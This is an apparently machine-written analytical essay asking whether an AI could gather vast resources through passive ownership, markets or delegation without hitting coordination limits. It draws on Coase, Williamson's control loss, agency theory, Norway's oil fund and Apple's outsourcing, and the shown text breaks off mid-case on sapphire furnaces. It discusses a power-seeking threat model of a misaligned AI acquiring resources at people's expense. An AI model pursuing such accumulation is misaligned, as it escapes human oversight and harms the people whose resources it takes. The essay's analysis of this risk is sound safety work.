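# Owning resources without managing them: whether passive holdings free an AI from limits on control

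## Limits on managing and limits on owning

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, including resources. An AI that aims to prove theorems, cure a disease or make paperclips could use more computers, electricity and money. Someone who didn't know an AI's final goal might therefore still guess that it would want these things. In *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro included a drive to acquire resources and use them efficiently among the drives he expected in goal-seeking systems. Writers on AI safety care about the thesis because a capable AI with goals that people do not share might gather resources at people's expense. They disagree about how much the thesis can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth"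 in it but allows that it may predict little about an agent whose goals nobody knows. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that knowing a thing is useful to an agent is not enough to know how far the agent would go to get it.

Resources also cost something to acquire and use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a wider set of options cannot lower the best result an agent can expect, provided that the old options keep their value and stay available at no extra cost. Large holdings may well fail to meet that condition. Somebody has to decide what a mine, a data centre and a shipping line do each day, check whether they did it, and keep them from interfering with one another. If the cost of this work rises faster than what the holdings bring in, then past some size an agent does better to stop acquiring more.

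Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, come close to stating this objection for AI. They argue that large organisations adapt slowly even when AI helps the managers, because no central planner, human or AI, can process all the scattered information that a big, fast-moving system produces. Delegating work does not remove the difficulty, since somebody must monitor those who do it, and the monitoring can cancel out the gain. Both authors founded a company that builds infrastructure for the market of small specialised agents they predict. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) likewise applies the economics of oversized firms to organisations of AI agents, with monitoring and coordination among the costs that grow with size.

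One reply is that an agent can own a great deal without running any of it. It needs two terms. The owner of an asset is whoever holds the legal or recognised claim to it, whether or not they run it; the operator is whoever runs it from day to day, and may be a manager, a contractor or a subordinate AI system. The reply has no canonical statement, but its premises are roughly these:

1. Coordination costs rise with the number and variety of assets that an agent runs itself.
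2. An agent can own an asset that somebody else runs, or use its wealth to buy what such assets produce. It can do so through passive stakes, through markets or through delegation.
3. Wealth held in these ways still serves the agent's goals.
4. The cost of holding it in these ways rises slowly, if at all, with the amount held.
5. So coordination costs limit how much an agent can operate and put no comparable limit on how much it can own, and an AI that wanted resources would have no reason to stop.

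A passive stake gives its owner income and perhaps a vote, but no part in running the asset, such as a few shares in each of several thousand companies. An AI that relies on markets would hold money or something it could sell, and would buy computing time or steel when it needed them, without caring who made the steel or how. An AI that delegates would own whole enterprises and put subordinates in charge, perhaps copies of itself, who could hire their own subordinates.

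Owners can leave management to others, as rich people often do. It is doubtful whether the arrangement keeps serving the owner's goals and whether it stays cheap. Economists have studied both questions for most of a century, but with human owners and human operators in mind.

### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) used a single comparison of costs to explain why firms exist if prices coordinate production well, and why one firm does not make everything if firms coordinate it better. Using a market is costly because a buyer has to discover the going prices, then negotiate and conclude a contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many such contracts with one, under which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. A firm, in Coase's sense, consists of the transactions that an entrepreneur directs in this way instead of leaving them to prices.

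Directing resources inside a firm also has costs, and Coase gave three reasons why these eventually limit its growth. Each extra transaction may cost more to organise than the last. An entrepreneur with more labour and materials to allocate will more often fail to put them where they are worth most. Some inputs may also cost a large firm more, because small firms have other attractions for the people who supply them. The firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying it out on the market or leaving it to another firm. Coase expected firms to reach that point sooner when their transactions were spread over more places, differed more in kind, or involved prices that were more likely to change. He thought the telephone would tend to make firms larger, but added in a footnote that an invention that lowers the cost of directing resources may lower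 the cost of using markets even more, which would make firms smaller.

Much of this supports the reply. Coase draws the firm's boundary around what an entrepreneur directs, and his argument doesn't rule out spending the profits on shares in a firm that somebody else directs. He also defended paying for results without supervising the work. The economist Frank Knight had held that one person would hardly ever guarantee another a fixed payment without the power to direct what the other did. Coase thought this plainly wrong, since a contractor receives a fixed sum for doing specified work that nobody directs.

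His account of when markets work badly is less convenient for an AI with large plans. A buyer of goods can usually state the main items in advance, but a buyer of long-term services often does not yet know which of several courses of action will be useful. The contract then sets only the limits of what the supplier must do, and the buyer gives directions later, which makes the relation something like a firm. An AI that knew exactly what it wanted could buy it, but the more its needs depended on what it had yet to learn, the more it would have to go back to directing people or machines, with the costs that brings.

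### How intention leaks away down a hierarchy

Coase did not say how fast the costs of direction rise. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, modeled one source of these costs. A manager can direct only so many subordinates, a limit that management theorists call the span of control. A bigger workforce therefore needs more layers of managers, and every order and report has to pass through all of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the span of control to AI, as the number of AI agents that one human expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors.

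Williamson took the mechanism from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. Names and numbers were usually lost within a few retellings. In one chain, eighteen people redrew an owl, each from the previous person's sketch, and the last drawing was recognisably a cat. Williamson reasoned that instructions and reports in a company must be distorted in much the same way. He used the term control loss for the share of an owner's intention that is lost as orders and reports pass through layers of operators. Conflicting aims make control loss worse, but it occurs even if everyone in the chain wants exactly what the person at the top wants.

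The model needs three quantities. Let *s* be the span of control, *n* the number of levels, with one person at the top, and β the fraction of a superior's intention that a subordinate actually carries out, somewhere between 0 and 1. The bottom level then has s^(n−1) workers. Orders reach them after n−1 handovers, and at each handover only the fraction β survives, so the effective work at the bottom is proportional to

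(βs)^(n−1).

With a span of 8 and a β of 0.9, each superior has eight subordinates, and each subordinate does nine tenths of what the superior intended. After four handovers, about 34 percent of the original intention is lost, since 0.9⁴ is 0.656. After seven handovers, when the hierarchy reaches about two million workers, 52 percent of their work no longer serves the purpose of the person at the top, even though no one in the chain has cheated.

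On its own this does not limit size at all. Each new layer multiplies the workforce by 8 and the effective work by 7.2, so a taller hierarchy always gets more done. The limit comes from a further assumption about pay: wages go to every worker in full, however little of the work is of use to the top. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate Williamson's expression for what is left after costs, which in the present notation is

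(P − r)(βs)^(n−1) − w·s^n/(s − b).

Here P is the price of a unit of output, r the cost of materials and other non-wage inputs per unit, w the wage of a production worker, and b the factor by which pay rises with each step up the hierarchy. An extra layer multiplies payroll by *s* but revenue by only β*s*, so if β is below 1, payroll eventually exceeds revenue as layers are added.

Some invented figures make the turning point visible. Suppose that a worker who carried out the top's intention in full would bring in 100 after materials, and that each worker at the bottom costs 60, counting a share of the managers' pay. With the same span of 8 and β of 0.9:

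| Handovers | Workers at the bottom | Intention that survives | Profit per worker | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 512 | 73% | 12.9 | 6,605 |
| 4 | 4,096 | 66% | 5.6 | 22,979 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 59% | −1.0 | −31,162 |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 48% | −12.2 | about −25.5 million |

The best hierarchy here has four handovers, but that number is extremely sensitive to β. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.95, with everything else unchanged, increases it to nine, with some 134 million workers at the bottom. At a β of exactly 1, the limit vanishes. Williamson's model therefore gives good reason to expect some limit on any hierarchy that loses something at each layer, but almost no indication of where that limit lies until somebody measures the loss. This matters a good deal for AI because *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) and *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) both suggest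 that AI agents could escape many of the limits on human coordination.

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz questioned the model itself in 1978. They argued that whether hierarchy limits the size of a firm depends on how supervision works, and that it need not do so if employees cannot tell when somebody is checking on them. van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, citing a later mathematical refutation, and go further than Williamson did. They simulated one superior and one subordinate exchanging orders and reports over 100 rounds of decisions, with no cheating on either side, and in eight runs out of ten control collapsed suddenly and for good. They conclude that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. That seems too strong, because the collapse depended on an assumption they added. In an earlier version of the simulation, the quality of the answers fell only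 in proportion to the quality of the questions, and control did not collapse. It collapsed once they assumed that poor information distorts the next message more than proportionally. Bartlett's experiments lend that assumption some support, but the modellers chose the exponent that sets the strength of the distortion.

Williamson's model applies more or less directly to an AI that delegates. Each subordinate system that hires its own subordinates adds a layer that the owner's intention must pass through. The AI could avoid building one enormous hierarchy by owning ten thousand separate firms, each of a sensible size, and this is probably the best point in favour of the reply. But somebody must still choose the heads of those firms, read the accounts and dismiss the heads who do badly, and whoever does so is another layer with a very wide span of control.

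Passive stakes avoid the problem differently, because a shareholder with 0.01% of a company gives no orders that could be garbled. For the same reason, the company doesn't carry out the shareholder's intentions, apart from a wish for dividends that its managers may or may not share.

### Title, income and control

"Owning" in the reply covers title, income and control, which often go together but can be held separately. Title is the recognised claim to an asset, income is the right to its proceeds, and control is the power to decide how it is used. A taxi driver who owns the cab has all three. If the owner leases the cab to another driver, the owner keeps the title and receives rent, but the other driver controls the cab on the road. In an ordinary trust, the trustee holds the title and makes the decisions, and the beneficiary receives the income.

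The lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means made this separation famous in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932). They examined who actually controlled each of the 200 largest American companies outside banking. Management controlled 44 percent of them, which held 58 percent of the group's wealth, because shareholdings were so scattered that no owner had enough votes to challenge it. The shareholders still owned their shares and were entitled to whatever dividends the directors chose to declare.

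Ownership without management was already possible on a vast scale in 1930, among investors with no special talent for coordination, which supports the reply. But those investors held mostly title and income. That may be all an AI needs if it wants resources only to spend the proceeds. An AI that wants a steelworks to make one thing rather than another, or a laboratory to switch to different research, also needs control, which a scattered shareholder does not have.

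In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling examined the cost of separating ownership from management. They defined agency cost as the sum of what the owner spends on monitoring the operator, what the operator spends on guarantees of good behaviour (which they called bonding), and the harm that remains after both. In their leading example, a founder runs a company and owns all of it, and so pays the full price of a grander office. After selling 40 percent of the shares to outsiders, the founder pays only 60 cents of each dollar spent on the office and will tend to spend more. The outsiders can anticipate this, so they offer less for the shares.

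A passive owner who foresees the waste and buys at a matching discount can still earn a normal return. Agency costs therefore make passive holdings worth less than the same assets would be to an owner who could run them, though not worthless. The loss is greatest for an owner who failed to foresee the operator's behaviour.

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), which applies the theory to AI, observes that monitoring and guarantees reduce the loss but do not eliminate it. It adds that the skills and habits of operators that learn can change after the owner has handed over authority, so an inspection at the time of hiring goes out of date. Delegation down a chain also raises the question of who may appoint whom. The common law lets an agent appoint a subagent with the principal's consent, or in an emergency when the agent cannot reach the principal. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns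 that these rules and theories may not carry over easily to AI, because lawyers and economists developed them around human beings.

No contract between owner and operator covers everything that might happen. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart based a theory of ownership on this fact in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986). They defined owning an asset as holding the residual control rights over it, the rights to decide whatever the contract leaves open. One of their examples is the list of clients that an insurance agent builds up. If the agent and the insurer disagree about something their contract doesn't cover, whoever owns the list can keep the other away from the clients. Both know this beforehand, so ownership of the list also affects how hard the agent will work to extend it. An owner who takes all the residual rights therefore gets less effort from the operator.

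The gap also exists between people and AI systems. Hadfield and Koh compare the goals a designer gives an AI to an incomplete contract, because no designer can specify in advance how the AI should act in every situation. An AI that wrote instructions for its own subordinates would presumably face the same problem, though it might write better instructions.

The reply is most attractive when the owner keeps only residual rights. An owner could leave every daily decision to the operator and decide only when something unforeseen comes up, perhaps once in ten years, which would take very little attention. But this right is useful only if the operator has to comply, and the reason to comply comes from outside the contract: a court that will enforce the owner's claim, a vote large enough to replace the board, the operator's hope of further business, or physical possession of something the operator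 needs. An owner with none of these can't stop the operator from keeping the proceeds as well as the control.

Norway's oil fund, Apple, Berkshire Hathaway and the outside shareholders of Russian companies in the 1990s have all owned things that other people ran, with very different results. For each of them, and for any AI that tried to do the same, the reply depends on which of title, income and control the owner kept, what keeping it required, and what the owner could do to an operator who stopped obeying.

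## Norway's oil fund: small stakes in thousands of companies

Norway's oil fund, officially the Government Pension Fund Global, invests the state's oil and gas income abroad so that later generations can share in it. On 30 September 2026 it was worth 22,014 billion kroner, about 2 trillion euros, according to *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026) by the Norwegian public broadcaster NRK. It holds stakes in more than 7,100 companies, and Boursorama's *26 milliards d'euros envolés* (2026) calls it the biggest investor in the world's stock markets, excluding firms that manage other people's money. At the end of 2025 it owned an average of 1.5 percent of the world's listed companies, and Norges Bank Investment Management, the arm of Norway's central bank that runs it, had 678 employees.

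The fund separates ownership from operation at two levels. The Norwegian people own the fund, through their parliament and finance ministry, and the central bank operates it. The fund owns shares in companies that other people operate. The state has kept firm control over the central bank. The ministry decides the fund's broad composition, caps spending on its management, and in November 2025 stopped the bank from excluding more companies on ethical grounds until a new ethical framework is in place. The fund has very little control over the companies whose shares it owns.

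### How so few people hold so much

The ministry has already made the biggest decision, which is what to buy. It gives the central bank a benchmark of 70 percent shares and 30 percent bonds. The share portion is drawn from the FTSE Global All Cap Index and contained 7,397 companies at the end of 2025. The index weights companies largely by market value, so the prices other investors pay determine roughly how much the fund should hold in each company. The fund's staff may depart only slightly from the benchmark. The ministry limits the expected tracking error, a measure of how much the fund's return is likely to differ from the benchmark's in a normal year, to 1.25 percentage points. The expected tracking error was 0.37 percentage points at the end of 2025.

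Outside firms and computers do most of the routine work. A global custodian, which holds securities for investors, helps register the fund's shares and bonds with depositories around the world. Custody accounts for 6 percent of management costs. In its review of 2023 to 2025, Norges Bank Investment Management counted 1,419,552 settled trades and 182,586 corporate actions, restructurings and similar events. By 2025, 98.1 percent of transactions were fully automatic.

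In 2025 the fund spent 2.3 basis points on internal management, or 2.3 kroner for every 10,000 it held. Fees to outside managers brought the total to 3.8 basis points. The fund hires these managers mainly for emerging markets and small companies. They ran 5 percent of its assets and accounted for 39 percent of its management costs. Per krone invested, they cost about sixteen times as much as the fund's broad holdings of the market. They have added some 93 billion kroner after costs since the late 1990s. The difference in cost suggests that most of the fund is cheap to run because nobody examines most of its holdings closely.

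The fund's figures support the reply's fourth premise, that the cost of passive holding rises slowly with the amount held. Between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, the fund's value grew by 71 percent and its staff by 19 percent, while internal costs fell from 3.0 to 2.3 basis points. Most of the growth in value came from investment returns, however, and a share is no harder to look after when its price doubles. The number of companies fell from 8,659 to 7,201 during 2025, mainly because the ministry decided that year to remove small companies in emerging markets from the fund's benchmark. It did so to reduce complexity, which can be a problem even for an owner that runs none of its companies.

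The fund also benefits from a lot of monitoring that it doesn't pay for. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts, and analysts, lenders, journalists and rival investors check them for problems. If they find any, the share price falls, and so does the company's weight in an index that follows prices. Most of these markets also have laws that restrain tunnelling, in which those who control a company move value out of it to themselves. The fund does some work to maintain these conditions, and in 2025 it answered 34 public consultations on matters such as company reporting and shareholder rights.

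Investors cannot all rely on other people's research. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices already reflected all useful information, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. Norway can follow the market cheaply because others own the remaining 98.5 percent and some of them research the companies. An AI that bought a large part of the market would have fewer investors to follow and would have to do more of the research itself.

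### What the fund leaves to the companies

At the end of 2025 the fund's own analysts covered 748 companies, about one in ten. Over three years its staff held 9,413 meetings with 2,029 companies, so most of the companies in the portfolio probably had none. Staff do focus on the larger holdings, though. The 1,439 companies with which they discussed governance or sustainability made up 77 percent of the share portfolio's value.

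Voting reaches much further. In 2025 the fund voted on 108,325 proposals at 10,873 shareholder meetings. Portfolio managers, who know the companies best, took part in the voting decisions at 613 companies; at the others, the fund presumably relied mostly on its general voting guidelines. Norges Bank Investment Management reports that it sided with the board on 94 percent of resolutions, and on every item at 70 percent of meetings. Many resolutions are routine, and a board may drop a proposal that it expects to lose, so the 94 percent figure alone doesn't show that the fund defers too readily to boards. On some questions the fund often objects. It opposed the election of the chair at 339 American companies because the same person was also chief executive, compared with 343 the year before.

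The fund says that it does not "dictate operational decisions" and that, as a minority investor, it "cannot direct companies to take action". The ministry ensures this by capping the fund's stake at 10 percent of the voting shares in any one company, except real estate companies. Outside real estate, the fund's largest stake at the end of 2025 was 9.2 percent of Croda, a British chemicals company.

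Two cases show what happens when the fund tries to change a company's conduct. In 2013 the ministry asked the central bank to raise oil spills in the Niger Delta with Shell. The talks ended in 2025, after Shell had sold its onshore business in Nigeria. The sale ended the fund's indirect ownership of those assets but did not itself clean up any oil. In 2024 the fund set out to discuss human rights risks, including sexual violence and labour abuses, with the French group Bolloré and a related company. After attempts at dialogue, the central bank excluded both companies from the fund the next year. A shareholder who cannot get a company to change can sell its shares, but this leaves the company's conduct to whoever buys them.

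Persuasion may still do some good. The fund's staff compared 59 companies that they had pressed to adopt climate targets with two groups of similar companies that they had not approached. Seventeen percent of the 59, about ten companies, set targets validated by science-based standards, a higher rate than in either comparison group. But the fund chose which companies to approach, so they may have differed from the others in other ways, and it also ran the study itself. Even if its pressure led to all of those targets, about five in six of the companies did not do what a shareholder with 2 trillion euros had asked.

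The arrangement has still given the Norwegian state what it mainly wants from the fund, which is money. Between 1998 and 2025 the fund returned 6.6 percent a year, or 4.3 percent after inflation and costs. It has done worse with the buildings it owns outside the stock market, which take more managing than shares do. From 2017 to 2025 they returned 2.75 percent a year, while the shares and bonds sold to pay for them would have returned 4.89 percent. Higher interest rates and a poor market for American offices account for some of that gap, but the fund responded by delegating more of the properties' management and buying more of them through funds run by others.

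### Using AI to watch the companies

One reason the fund gives most holdings so little attention is that researching seven thousand companies takes a lot of people, and AI could weaken that reason. In 2025 the fund began using large language models to screen every company on the day it enters the share portfolio. The models search public information, look further into possible problems, and flag companies with potential links to forced labour, corruption or fraud within 24 hours of a purchase. The fund finds this most useful for small companies in emerging markets, where a scandal may appear only in a local newspaper in the local language. A person reviews the findings before anyone decides to sell.

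The fund reports that "in multiple instances" it sold such shares before the wider market reacted, but it doesn't give a figure for the losses it avoided. In an internal survey, employees estimated that AI tools made them 20 percent more productive on average, but their estimates don't show whether they would have got less done without the tools. The fund also estimates that it saved 5.8 billion kroner in trading costs over three years. It credits machine learning together with reorganised trading teams, larger block trades and better market conditions, so the estimate doesn't show how much of the saving came from AI.

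Between 2012 and 2025, the fund made 633 decisions to sell companies that looked risky, whether people or machines spotted the risk. Together, these decisions added 0.68 percentage points to the cumulative return on its shares, or about 0.01 points a year. In 2025, the first year of the new screening, they reduced the return by 0.04 points. One year is too short to judge the AI tools, and they will probably improve. But the longer record suggests that even good warnings are worth only a modest amount to an owner with small stakes in thousands of companies.

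A warning also doesn't give the fund more votes. If the fund learns from a model that a supplier in which it holds 1.5 percent uses forced labour, it can write to the board, vote against some directors at the next annual meeting, or sell its shares. It would have had the same options if an analyst had found this out earlier.

### The argument over index funds

Most passive investors use index funds, which hold the companies in an index on savers' behalf and charge very little. Legal scholars disagree about how well these funds oversee the companies they own. In *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance* (2019), Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst argue that they do it poorly, mainly because the fund manager pays for monitoring while savers receive nearly all the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a manager charges 0.1 percent a year and its funds hold a billion dollars' worth of a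 company. If better monitoring raised the value of that stake by 1 percent, the savers would gain 10 million dollars and the manager would collect an extra 10,000 dollars a year in fees. Rival funds that track the same index would gain just as much without doing any monitoring, so the effort would not attract customers either.

Bebchuk and Hirst found that fund managers had small teams for stewardship, the work of voting and talking to companies. BlackRock, the largest manager, had 45 people, Vanguard had 21 and State Street had 12, while each held shares in more than ten thousand companies. Bebchuk and Hirst also thought that managers had reasons to be lenient with corporate executives, since they sell services to the same companies and fear a political backlash if they seem too powerful.

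Norway's fund doesn't depend on fees from savers, but part of the argument still applies. The ministry compares the fund's return with the benchmark's. If the fund holds a company at its benchmark weight and persuades it to run itself better, both returns rise equally and the fund looks no more skilful. Norway becomes richer, but with a stake of 1.5 percent, an extra krone spent on monitoring pays for itself only if it raises the company's value by about 67 kroner.

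Defenders of index funds think this is too much to ask of a shareholder. Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock argued in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance* (2020) that the big managers hold so much stock that even a small fraction of the gains gives them a stronger financial reason to vote well than most other investors have. Many questions, such as whether all directors should stand for election every year, also come up at hundreds of companies, so a manager can study them once. Index funds don't have to find the problems themselves, either. Ronald Gilson and Jeffrey Gordon described in *The Agency Costs of Agency Capitalism* (2013) how activist hedge funds pick out badly run companies and propose changes, which the large institutions then decide on by voting. Investors who are free to sell also put some pressure on executives, who often receive much of their pay in shares, because heavy selling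 lowers the share price. Norway's fund can threaten to sell, within its limits, but an index fund can hardly do so while the company remains in the index.

Studies disagree about whether passive investors hold managers to account. Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim, in *Passive Investors, Not Passive Owners* (2016), compared companies near the border between two American share indexes, which end up with different amounts of passive ownership. Those with more passive ownership had more independent directors and fewer takeover defences. Davidson Heath and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Do Index Funds Monitor?* (2022). In their data, index funds opposed management less often than active funds did on contentious questions, and they found no sign that index funds made up for it by talking to companies in private. Votes and the threat of sale seem to restrain managers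 to some extent, but it is much less clear that they would be enough if nearly all shareholders were passive.

An owner's legal powers can shrink while its holdings stay the same. Since 2025 American regulators have been more concerned that big shareholders might interfere too much. In February of that year the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned that a large investor that presses management to change course, for instance by tying its vote on directors to a demand, may lose the right to use a short disclosure form meant for passive holders. BlackRock and Vanguard briefly suspended their meetings with companies while they worked out what they could still say. Norges Bank Investment Management's *GPFG half year results 2026* (2026), the Norwegian fund's slides for August 2026, lists fewer voting rights, less opportunity to hold boards to account and reduced reporting as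 ways in which shareholders' rights are weakening around the world.

AI has begun to take over some of the paperwork of voting. Many investors used to rely on proxy advisers, firms that read the proposals for thousands of meetings and recommend how to vote. In January 2026 the asset management arm of JPMorgan Chase announced that it would stop using them for its American votes and would use its own AI system to gather and analyse the information. Tools like this weaken the part of Bebchuk and Hirst's argument that rests on the cost of monitoring, because good software lets 45 people read far more. They don't change the other part, which is that most of the benefit goes to other shareholders.

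### Shares that Norway owns and cannot sell

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, the Norwegian government decided to freeze the fund's Russian investments and then sell them all, according to The Nordic Page's *Norway's sovereign wealth fund will freeze its investments in Russia* (2022). The holdings were worth about $3 billion at the end of 2021. By mid-2022 the fund still held most of them but had cut their estimated value by 87 percent, *Norway oil fund marks down Russia stocks by 87%* reported.

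The fund has still not managed to sell all its Russian shares. ArcticToday's *Norway should begin process of divesting Russian assets, central bank says* explains that a foreign owner needs approval from a Russian government commission to sell shares inside Russia, and that shares sold to another foreigner remain frozen. Western sanctions also restrict sales. In December 2024 the finance ministry gave the fund permission to sell if it could do so without breaching sanctions, as reported in Euromaidan Press' *Norway’s wealth fund can sell off its Russian stocks* (2024). A year later the fund still held shares in 46 Russian companies, which it valued at 1.37 billion kroner. These included 0.87 percent of the oil company Lukoil and a stake in VK, whose social network has blocked the pages of journalists and opposition politicians. In The Barents Observer's *Norway’s wealth fund stuck with stocks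 in 46 Russian companies*, a spokesperson for the fund said that these holdings reflected the difficulty of selling and were "not active investment decisions on our part".

The latest half-year accounts, Norges Bank Investment Management's *The investments* (2026), list the Russian shares at 1.4 billion kroner on 30 June 2026, unchanged since the end of 2025. This is an estimate, since there is no open market in which the fund could test it. Norway has kept its title, in the sense that the shares are still on its books and no one has formally taken them away, but it can no longer sell them. Under rules that Moscow introduced in 2022, dividends for shareholders from countries it considers unfriendly generally go into restricted accounts inside Russia. Norway's own decision, Western sanctions and Russian controls were enough to cut Norway off from the value of its shares, without the companies'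 managers having to cheat anyone.

Spreading its money widely limited the fund's losses in Russia. Its Russian shares made up roughly 0.2 percent of the fund at the end of 2021, and it has since earned many times what it lost on them. Diversification protects against a loss in one small market, but it works less well if the owner's size itself attracts trouble, and there is some concern in Norway that it might. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Geopolitisk risiko og konsentrasjonsrisiko i aksjeindeksen for Statens pensjonsfond utland* (2026), a letter to the finance ministry, cites a government committee's view that a large state fund may run a higher risk of freezing or confiscation than similar private money, though the committee said it had no grounds for calling this a general pattern. In January 2026 an expert council went further, warning that the fund's growth had made it more visible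 and so increased its political risk. The possible results included heavier taxes, new regulation and, at the extreme, confiscation.

This bears on the fourth premise. The fund's staff and fees cost less per krone as it grew, but the risk of government interference may grow with its size, and the cost figure of 2.3 basis points doesn't include that risk. An AI with holdings on this scale would probably make governments at least as nervous as a pension fund for Norwegians does. It would also have trouble moving the money somewhere safer, because only the largest markets are big enough to absorb it. At the end of 2025, 52.9 percent of the Norwegian fund was in the United States.

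## Apple's suppliers: owned equipment run by contractors

Norway's fund accepts whatever its companies decide to make. An owner that needs a particular product, built to its own design by a certain date, cannot do that, but it may still be able to leave the factories to others. Apple does this on a huge scale, with reported revenue of $479 billion for the year to September 2026 (Apple, 2026). It designs its phones and computers, keeps the patents and a large reserve of cash, owns some of the machines that make the products, and pays other companies to run nearly all the factories.

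### What Apple owns and what it only uses

Outside partners, mostly in Asia, do the final assembly of substantially all of Apple's hardware, according to its *Form 10-K* (2025), the company's annual report to American regulators. Apple chooses many of the parts, negotiates their prices, and buys them to resell to these partners. The financial writer Sean (2026) reports in *What Does Apple Do?*, citing the latest annual filing, that manufacturers owed Apple $39.9 billion in September 2026, mostly for such parts, and that two of them owed 72 percent of the total.

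Apple's accounts don't list the equipment in suppliers' factories separately. They group all its machinery with its internal software, which together had originally cost $83.4 billion as of September 2025. The book value of Apple's property and equipment outside the United States, $9.6 billion, is a rough ceiling for the equipment at suppliers abroad. That total includes shops, offices and data centres, and only $3.6 billion of it was in mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Book value falls as machines age, so the equipment cost more than this to buy. Even so, $9.6 billion is small beside the $194 billion cost of the products Apple sold that year.

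Apple also leases equipment. It recorded $16.1 billion of variable lease costs in 2025, which depend mainly on how much of the leased assets' output it buys. So it seems to pay for some production lines by the piece, without owning or running them.

Apple's main tie to its suppliers is a promise to buy. In September 2026 it had committed to $89.7 billion of manufacturing purchases, up from $56.2 billion a year earlier and about ten times what it had spent on property and equipment during the year. All but $7 billion was due within twelve months. Apple can spend the following year's money elsewhere if another supplier can do the work, whereas a company that owned the factories would have to keep them busy or close them.

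Apple admits in its annual reports that outsourcing reduces its direct control over production, and that this has at times raised the cost or lowered the quality or quantity of its goods. Apple gets many components from a single source, and it warns that such a supplier may fail or decide to make common parts instead of Apple's custom ones. Changing suppliers takes considerable time and money.

### How prices replace orders

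Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) gives the classic reason why a buyer can manage with so little direction. Much useful knowledge, such as which machine is idle this week, is local and soon out of date, and no central planner can collect it in time. Prices pass on the part that other people need. If a tin mine fails or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises and tin users economise, though few of them know what happened.

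Something similar happened with memory chips in 2026, when demand from AI companies drove up the price. *Apple, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Apple bought early, increasing its stock of components from $2.1 billion to $10.4 billion in a year, and raised the prices of many products. Apple's buyers must have known why memory was expensive, but they could have reacted the same way without knowing. However, prices did not protect them from the shortage. Money buys less of anything that other rich buyers also want, and an AI that saved money to buy computing power would be bidding against the companies that made memory scarce.

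Competition between suppliers further reduces how much the buyer has to direct them. A buyer with two capable suppliers doesn't have to work out how either could cut its costs. It can offer the next order to the cheaper one, which gives the loser a strong reason to find savings that the buyer would never have noticed. Even if AI makes central direction easier, as some economists expect, asking for a second quotation will often take less work.

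All this requires a rival to turn to. A supplier can't easily find another buyer for a machine only one customer can use, nor can a customer easily change suppliers after designing its product around a part only one of them can make.

### Hold-up

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, analysed the resulting danger, which economists call hold-up. One party makes an investment that is worth much less outside the relationship, and the other party then threatens to leave unless it gets better terms. The amount at risk is the difference between what the investment earns with the present partner and what it could earn with the next best one.

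Suppose a contractor spends $100 million on machines that make a part for one phone company. The phone company has promised to pay $150 million for the parts, and running the machines costs $40 million, so the contractor expects a profit of $10 million. Once the machines are in place, the contractor cannot get the $100 million back. If its best alternative customer would leave it only $30 million after running costs, the phone company can hold it up by cutting the price by almost $80 million, to just over $70 million. The contractor will still do better by accepting than by leaving, but it will lose almost $70 million on the project.

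The contractor may also threaten the phone company. If the company has already announced the phone, would lose $200 million by launching it without the part, and can't find another supplier in time, the contractor can demand most of that $200 million on top of the agreed price.

Contract penalties and the wish for future business give some protection. But Klein and colleagues assumed that as assets become more specialised, the cost of protecting them by contract rises faster than the cost of doing the work inside one firm. If that is right, an owner has most reason to go back to managing when its needs are most unusual.

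Owning only the machines is a middle course. If the phone company itself pays the $100 million for the machines and keeps the residual control rights over them, the contractor has little invested that the company could exploit, and the company can move the machines elsewhere if the contractor demands more. Kirk Monteverde and David Teece found in *Appropriable Rents and Quasi-Vertical Integration* (1982) that carmakers were more likely to own the tools their suppliers used when more value was exposed to hold-up. Apple seems to do the same. In the mid-2010s, its annual reports described its long-lived assets in China as mainly production tooling and equipment, along with its shops.

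Knowledge of how to use machines does not move with them. In 1926 General Motors took full ownership of Fisher Body, which made its car bodies. Klein and colleagues blamed hold-up by Fisher, but Coase rejected this account in *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (2000), and whether Fisher ever held up General Motors is still in dispute. In *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* (1988), Klein argued that General Motors had acquired an organisation, with know-how spread among its staff, that it could not have obtained by buying machines.

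### The sapphire furnaces

In 2013 Apple wanted large amounts of synthetic sapphire, a very hard transparent crystal, for its devices. GT Advanced Technologies, a New Hampshire company, sold furnaces for growing sapphire but had little experience of producing it in bulk. Fortune's *Apple and GTAT what went wrong* (2014) printed extracts from a declaration that Daniel Squiller, GT's chief operating officer, later made to the bankruptcy court. Squiller said that Apple at first proposed to buy the furnaces and have GT run them, but then changed the plan so that GT would own the furnaces and Apple would lend it the money.

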